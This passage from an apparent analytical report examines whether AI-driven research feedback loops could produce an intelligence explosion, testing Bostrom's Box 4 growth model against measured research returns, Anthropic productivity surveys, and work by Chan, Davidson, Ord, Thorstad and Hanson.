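The real gain in output could easily have been much lower than fourfold. METR (2026) notes that in its early 2025 study, people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. A fourfold gain in output means that a task takes 75% less time. If the real saving were 40 points smaller, or 35%, output would rise only about 1.5-fold. That study used older tools and different workers, so this calculation illustrates how much such an error matters and is not a corrected estimate. METR (2026) also reviewed the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company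 had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended larger samples and more detailed response options.

Anthropic itself judges the overall effect to be much smaller than the poll suggests. In its August 2026 risk report, the company says AI has made its research significantly faster, but it does not yet believe the research is going twice as fast as it would otherwise, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, likewise reports no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. These conclusions are partly matters of opinion, because the best task-based tests of automated research have saturated and no longer distinguish between models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the August document, notes that this saturation has made the company less confident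 in its conclusion.

AI writes most of the code, staff feel several times as productive, and research goes less than twice as fast. The difference may arise because AI adds less effort than the usage figures suggest, because some other input limits research, or because each doubling takes more effort than the last.

The second explanation is that research depends on computing power as well as labor. Ho and Whitfill estimated that labor accounts for about a third of research input at OpenAI and computing power for the rest. If the same is true of Anthropic, and λ is 1, quadrupling the output of labor speeds up research by a factor of 4^0.33, or 1.58. Doubling the pace would take about eight times as much labor. So even if the staff were right about their fourfold gain, Anthropic should not expect its research to go twice as fast.

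People can be a bottleneck as well as computers. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces code faster than engineers can check it. The company also reports having more ideas and prototypes than it can pursue. It cites Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI made half of a job 52 times as fast and the other half took as long as before, the whole job would still take just over half its original time.

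Rising difficulty, by contrast, can't explain why research goes less than twice as fast *as it would without AI*. Anthropic's researchers would face the same problems with or without Claude, so the difficulty affects both sides of the comparison equally. It could explain why progress stays at the same pace from year to year while total effort rises. If r is 1 and efficiency triples every year, effort must also triple every year to maintain that pace. A 58% gain in research input from AI would cover about five months of that growth. Someone looking only at the trend would see no acceleration, even though progress would have slowed without AI.

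Even then, recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense would have risen only if effort had grown faster than efficiency. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how fast total effort is now growing.

### The strength of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for progress to keep accelerating without growth in other inputs, though they appear to be strengthening. Their threshold of 15% per index point comes from the condition

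return to research × increase in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research each grew about threefold a year. The 6.5 is the number of points the Epoch Capabilities Index rises each time effective compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, so one point takes about 15% more efficiency. If a model that scores one point higher increases research effort by 15%, and the return is 1, the extra effort produces about 15% more efficiency, which is enough to gain the next point and sustain the cycle.

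They estimate the actual effect by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this range and the fourfold gain from Anthropic's staff survey at the end. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. Research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold over the same range to meet the threshold.

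They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They also note that speeding up human tasks speeds up research as a whole by less, since labor is only part of the input. The calculation is easy to repeat with other assumptions. The last column of the table below shows the product in their condition, which must exceed 1 for the condition to hold.

| Assumed gain over 16 points | Added research effort per point | Strength of feedback |
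|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, for all research input | 8.7% | 0.56 |
| Twofold, for all research input | 4.3% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold, for labor only (one third of input) | 2.9% | 0.19 |
| 1.4-fold, for all research input | 2.1% | 0.14 |

Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains ranging from 1.4-fold to twofold. They worked at many kinds of organizations, so their experience may differ from that of Anthropic's researchers.

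None of these values exceeds 1, but the first would if the return to research were above about 1.8. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, which counts papers as effort, was 1.89. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate, by Anson Ho, in which efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If inputs still grew threefold, the return would be 2.1 and the feedback strength about 1.2. Recent changes may instead have lowered the return. If OpenAI's hundredfold increase in computing for internal coding is typical, research input is growing much faster than threefold, and the threshold is higher than 15%.

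The average also does not show when the gain occurred. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points, it was about 17% per point there, just above the threshold. Such a late gain is plausible because Claude's share of merged code and the share of research it leads both rose steeply in 2026. The staff survey was also about Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8. The 9% figure is therefore only a rough indication that the feedback was below the threshold on average.

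Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. If other research inputs keep growing steadily, a strength of 0.56 eventually makes efficiency grow 2.3 times as fast as it would without the feedback (1/(1 − 0.56)). A strength of 0.19 gives a factor of 1.2. In both cases, progress would slow if the other inputs stopped growing.

Feedback above the threshold might not last, either. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI is better at improving some parts of training than others. It does best where results are easy to verify, as in the speedup test, but some of those parts have limited room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast. Once AI has made these gains, progress depends on the parts it can't improve, such as new architectures that take a long time to test. A laboratory could then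 report several months of rapid acceleration followed by a return to the old pace.

### The data that would tell the explanations apart

Each of the three explanations for the modest effect on the pace predicts a different result in an experiment that a laboratory could run.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| AI adds little effort | Teams with access to a better model complete only slightly more research than teams without it |
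| Another input holds research back | More researchers, human or AI, help little with fixed computing power and much more when computing power grows too |
| Each doubling takes more effort | Progress per year fails to rise even when every input grows together |

Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomized trials for the first comparison. These would have to measure finished research, because lines of code and hours of agent time can rise without any more discoveries. For the second, a laboratory could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power. This would be expensive, though less so if AI agents supplied the extra labor. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both doubled. Their answers would have some of the same weaknesses as answers to the AI Impacts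 question, but managers would be judging a decision they face in their work.

The third comparison needs a time series for efficiency and another for total research input. Estimates of how much computation went into the leading models have been uncertain since 2024, so outsiders can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of larger training runs. Total input is just as hard to establish because the laboratories publish almost nothing about how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI agents. Spending on agents has probably grown fastest. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report this breakdown in a standard form, along with AI's share of research contributions and the rate at which algorithms improve.

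## What the measured returns do to Bostrom's growth curve

In Bostrom's Box 4, every doubling takes the same effort, and the growth curve reaches a singularity, where it becomes infinite, 18 months after the crossover. According to the studies of chips and AI software, each doubling takes more effort than the last. Putting the returns they measured into Bostrom's equation delays the singularity by about five months if machine intelligence improves the way chips did, and by about ten years if it improves the way image-recognition software did. If r is 1 or less, the curve never reaches a singularity.

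### Box 4 with rising effort per doubling

After the crossover, Bostrom's equation is dI/dt = (c + I)·I, where the last factor expresses his inverse law. The idea production function gives a more general version. If researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), it is

dI/dt = k(c + I)·I^(1−β)

Setting β to 0 restores Box 4. For a fair comparison, let I and c both equal 1 at the crossover, and set k so that outside effort alone, at its crossover rate, would double the system in 18 months. Then k = (ln 2)/18 ≈ 0.0385 per month.

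The time that each small gain takes is the size of the gain divided by the speed of growth. Adding up these times from I = 1 to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

T = (1/k) ∫₁^∞ dI / [(1 + I)·I^(1−β)]

When β is 0, the integral equals ln 2 and T is 18 months. When β is 0.5, the integral equals π/2 and T is about 41 months. The other values need a numerical calculation. For large I, the expression inside the integral shrinks roughly as I^(β−2), so the integral is finite only if β is below 1, meaning r is above 1.

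Bostrom published only the first row of the table below. The other rows are new calculations from the integral, using the estimates of r for chips and software.

| r | Technology with this return | First doubling (months) | Thousandfold gain (months) | Singularity (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | None (Bostrom's assumption) | 7.5 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | Chips | 8.0 | 23 | 23 |
| 2 | None (for comparison) | 8.8 | 39 | 41 |
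| 1.9 | Language models | 8.9 | 41 | 43 |
| 1.2 | Computer vision | 9.9 | 92 | 141 |
| 1 | None (the threshold) | 10.5 | 161 | Never |
| 0.83 | Chess programs | 11.4 | 372 | Never |

An explosion in this model therefore requires r to be above 1, a much weaker condition than Bostrom's inverse law. But the explosion is much faster under his law, where a thousandfold gain takes a year and a half, compared with more than seven years when r is 1.2.

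The first doubling takes between 7.5 and 11.4 months in every row, so it is a poor guide to later growth. The curves separate because the differences compound. Once the AI does nearly all the work, each doubling takes 57% as long as the one before if r is 5, 89% if r is 1.2, and 115% if r is 0.83.

The value of r determines whether the singularity comes, but its date also depends on how much work is duplicated. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is still 2, but the singularity comes after 96 months instead of 41. The starting speed matters too, because all the times in the table are proportional to the 18-month doubling time that Bostrom assumed.

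### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 and get a much more dramatic result. They calculate that, once AI systems do all AI research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

With their averages of Ho and Whitfill's exponents (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), the growth rate of software quality, A, rises as A^0.39, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all nine take about 17 months.

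Part of the difference from the table above comes from those 4.5 months, compared with 7.5 months for the first doubling in Box 4. The shorter figure is an estimate of how quickly software improvements alone have recently doubled training efficiency. The unrealistically high λ also contributes, since lowering it to 1 while keeping the same r slows the acceleration somewhat.

| Assumptions | Months until progress is ten times as fast |
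|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' own | 17 |
| λ lowered to 1, with the same r | 23 |
| First doubling takes about 7.5 months, as in Box 4 or if efficiency triples every year | 29 |
| First doubling takes about 7.5 months and λ is 1 | 38 |

The values of r behind the average also vary widely. With λ at 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, progress reaches the tenfold pace after about 14 months if r is 1.9 and 37 months if r is 1.2.

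The two scenarios also begin at different stages of automation. Box 4 begins when the AI contributes half of the effort. The outside half stays constant, so doubling the AI's effort at first raises the total by only 50%. Chan and colleagues begin with full automation and assume that the artificial researchers initially make progress as fast as the field does today.

That starting speed could be too low. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day, so these computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million and assumes that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Even 2 million is far more than the thousands of people that leading AI companies employ, so the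 first doubling might take much less than 4.5 months.

But the calculation leaves out limits on computing power and data. When Ho and Whitfill correct for fixed computing power, all their central values of r fall below 1, and progress would then slow down after full automation. Chan and colleagues state that their figure of a year and a half assumes no other bottleneck emerges, so it is best read as what happens if computing power does not hold research back.

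### Falling productivity and growing effort

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that an intelligence explosion is unlikely because research gets harder. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He also cites the 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research, and argues that even a small decline becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

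Thorstad is right that the chip record contradicts the constant effort in Box 4. His conclusion that hardware recalcitrance has increased is true of the effort per doubling, but not of the effort per unit, which is what Bostrom means by recalcitrance.

His argument about compounding omits the fact that the available research effort also compounds if AI does the research. Suppose the technology doubles ten times and research effort grows in proportion to it.

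| r | Effort needed for a doubling | Effort available | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 times as much | 1,024 times as much | 256 times as fast |
| 1.2 | 323 times as much | 1,024 times as much | 3.2 times as fast |
| 0.83 | About 4,200 times as much | 1,024 times as much | A quarter as fast |

Research productivity falls in all three rows, but progress slows only in the last. Falling productivity is therefore compatible with an explosion, as long as r is above 1. Chip progress did not accelerate in this way under human engineers because their numbers grew far more slowly than chip density.

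Thorstad's second argument is more damaging. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. If intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, doubling capacity every 18 months does not double intelligence in the same period.

The growth model needs only the amount of research to increase, not intelligence to double. Suppose the AI's research effort grows as A^s, where A is the efficiency of its chips or software. With λ at 1, progress speeds up if s is greater than β, which is the same as s × r being greater than 1. Doubling the efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many copies of the same artificial researcher, so s is 1 if the copies are as useful as an equal number of new colleagues.

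How much this reply helps depends on r. At the return for chips, s has to exceed only 0.2, so even very poor use of extra computing power would be enough. If r is 1.2, s has to exceed 0.83, and extra copies of a mediocre researcher could easily fall short of that. Thorstad's second argument is therefore a serious objection to an explosion based on software alone.

### One project or a whole field

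Box 4 describes a single system that comes to contribute more to its own improvement than the rest of the world does. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could supply most of its own inputs. He debated the question with Yudkowsky in blog posts from 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps its main improvements secret and uses each generation of tools to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asks what evidence would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

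The closest real example Hanson knows is the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team used its own tools and understood earlier than almost anyone what computers would be good for. But it did not become radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation is that most tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

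Yudkowsky replied that the important difference is how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to make its next improvement. A mouse made Engelbart's engineers somewhat more efficient but did not change their brains, whereas a better AI is itself a better engineer. Hanson did not see why AI systems would accumulate a greater advantage than human teams with good tools.

In the growth model, Hanson's objection means that c shouldn't be constant. If the same advances also help the rest of the world, outside effort grows along with the project's own, and the crossover may never arrive for any single project. Today's laboratories partly fit this picture, since they buy chips from other companies and build on published research.

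This is a good objection to one project suddenly leaving everyone else behind, but it doesn't rule out an explosion across the whole field. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organizations and finds that shared improvements can make progress self-amplifying for the group even when it isn't for any member alone. Imagine five laboratories, where a 1% improvement at one leads to a further improvement of 0.3% there and 0.2% at each of the others. A laboratory working alone gets only 0.3% from each 1%, so its gains die out. If all five improve by 1%, each then improves by another 1.1%, with 0.3% from its own work and 0.8% from the others', so the gains keep growing.

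### Hard-to-automate tasks and slower loops

The growth model also assumes that AI can do every part of the research. Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, objects that the parts AI can't speed up would limit overall progress. If these parts made up a tenth of the work, then under Amdahl's law progress could approach but never reach Chan and colleagues' tenfold pace, however many artificial researchers a laboratory ran.

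The last tenth may shrink as AI learns to do more of it. Chan and colleagues cite *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin and two co-authors that models growth when some tasks remain hard to automate. In the model, growth still becomes infinite at a finite date if automation advances fast enough in both software and hardware research. Chan and colleagues call this evidence indirect, because nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

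Hardware matters here because AI could improve more than software. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three feedback loops. In the first, AI writes better AI software. In the second, it designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the third, robots build more chip factories and more chips.

| Loop | Main delay | Doublings of output per doubling of input | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible gain in effective compute |
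|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 1.2 | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | About 5 | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | At least about 1 | 80% | 10^5 |

Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three. These percentages are rough judgments that leave out regulation and war.

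The loop with the highest measured return is therefore not the fastest. If the generalized Box 4 equation described both technologies, and outside effort alone would double software efficiency in 4.5 months at the crossover rate, an r of 1.2 would lead to a singularity after 35 months. If outside effort alone would double chip performance in 24 months, an r of 5 would lead to one after 31 months. The calculation for chips, however, assumes that every new design immediately replaces all the chips in use. Davidson and colleagues estimate from the growth of Nvidia's sales that manufacturers would need about a year to print as many new chips as already exist. They also note that the historical return of 5 counts all research inputs, including equipment, and that thinking alone would achieve less.

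Slow hardware loops delay an explosion but don't necessarily prevent it. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, software progress accelerates until effective compute has grown about a thousandfold, then slows, and hardware later restarts the acceleration. In another, software progress never accelerates by itself, and growth begins at about the pace of 2020–2024 before chips and factories gradually speed it up. Davidson and colleagues consider Bostrom's fast transition, which takes days or less, very unlikely because computing power is limited and new models take months to train.

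### The time each cycle takes

Differential equations like Bostrom's implicitly assume that each improvement, however small, contributes to the next one without delay. In practice, an AI company has to finish and deploy a new model before the model can help design its successor.

Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of cycles can occur before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so the total is also finite, no matter how quickly the gains per cycle grow.

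Box 4 can be recalculated in this way. Keep Bostrom's inverse law and his starting speed, but let the system put its improvements to use only once every three months, roughly the time it takes to train a new model. Each step is then

new I = I + 3k·(1 + I)·I

| Months after the crossover | Box 4 | Three-month cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 18 | Infinite | 6 |
| 24 | – | 26 |
| 30 | – | 1,400 |
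| 36 | – | 6 billion |

With the measured returns, Bostrom's curve no longer has a singularity, but it still grows faster than any exponential. The thousandfold gain comes about a year later than in Box 4, and the system then passes a billion within six months. Bostrom never took the infinite value literally, and the delay does little to make his scenario less alarming.

A singularity is still possible if the cycles get shorter quickly enough. If the first cycle takes three months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many cycles fit into 30 months, and even a fixed gain per cycle adds up to infinity. But if the second cycle takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and so on, the total time has no limit and there is no singularity.

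Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some self-improvement loops are very short, such as an AI rewriting the program that manages its own work, but he expects their gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly improving one model after its main training as a possible way to avoid long training runs, but they say it is unclear how far this can go.

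Once cycles stop getting shorter, growth depends on the gain per cycle. If each cycle improves the system by the same percentage, growth settles into a steady exponential at machine speed, then levels off as the system approaches a limit. Davidson and colleagues suggest, as a theoretical limit rather than a forecast, that effective compute might at most double about once a day, roughly 100 times as fast as in recent years. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speedup would be dangerous, because it would bring a decade of ordinary progress every year.

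Generation time also makes early warnings harder to interpret. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In a model like the generalized Box 4, rising growth rates always lead to a singularity. But Ord points out that if this pattern continued, the measure would grow only as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. He recommends that companies report their generation times, because growth figures alone can't distinguish the two cases.

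### Returns beyond human level

All the estimates of r come from people improving machines that were, for most of the period, far less capable at research than the people were. The table for Box 4 extends those returns without limit. Thorstad criticizes a similar step by the philosopher David Chalmers, who used Alan Turing as an example to support his case for an explosion. Chalmers argued that Turing, with somewhat greater ability than an average person, produced a computer where the average person would have produced nothing. Thorstad replies that even if this is right about Turing, one point early in the history of computing is little evidence about the rest of the curve.

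World population shows the risk of such extrapolation. A 1960 model fitted a hyperbola, the same general type of curve as the one in Box 4, to the accelerating growth in population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and by 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

The return to AI research also has to fall eventually, because computation has physical limits. Chan and colleagues say that r must drop below 1, but that nobody knows how much progress is possible first. Davidson and colleagues estimate a trillionfold gain in software efficiency. They guess that the first AI to match top human experts will take about 10^29 operations to train, and estimate that a person learns with the equivalent of about 10^24, which leaves room for a gain of 100,000 times. They multiply this by ten million, their very uncertain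 estimate of how far software could surpass the brain. Progress could stop much earlier if neural networks can't become that efficient, or if the available training data leave out what a more capable system would need to learn.

Easy gains may run out before any physical limit matters, but a new method could make more of them available, as the Transformer did for language models. Machines may also avoid some of the causes of falling productivity. Thorstad accepts that part of the decline among human researchers comes from having to master more knowledge, which is much less of a problem for AI. But he thinks most of it comes from the difficulty of the problems, which is the same whoever works on them.

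The equation might fail when growth is very fast. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such models on technologies that grow by a few percent a year, far more slowly than AI would in an explosion. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, so a millionfold increase in researchers could achieve much less than the formula predicts. Cunningham and colleagues write that the return to research still needs to be measured when growth is not steady.

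Even an explosion that ends can make a system far more powerful. Suppose that r is 1.9 until the system has improved a thousandfold, then drops at once to 0.5. Under the generalized Box 4 equation, the thousandfold improvement takes 41 months. Growth is linear from then on, but fast enough that the system becomes another 13 times as powerful over the following year.

The practical effect of Bostrom's thousandfold gain depends on what system power in Box 4 measures. Davidson and colleagues estimate that each improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has recently required about a thousand times more effective compute. If system power measures effective compute, Bostrom's gain amounts to one such improvement. If it measures the number of equally capable researchers, a laboratory that started with the equivalent of a thousand such researchers would finish with the equivalent of a million.
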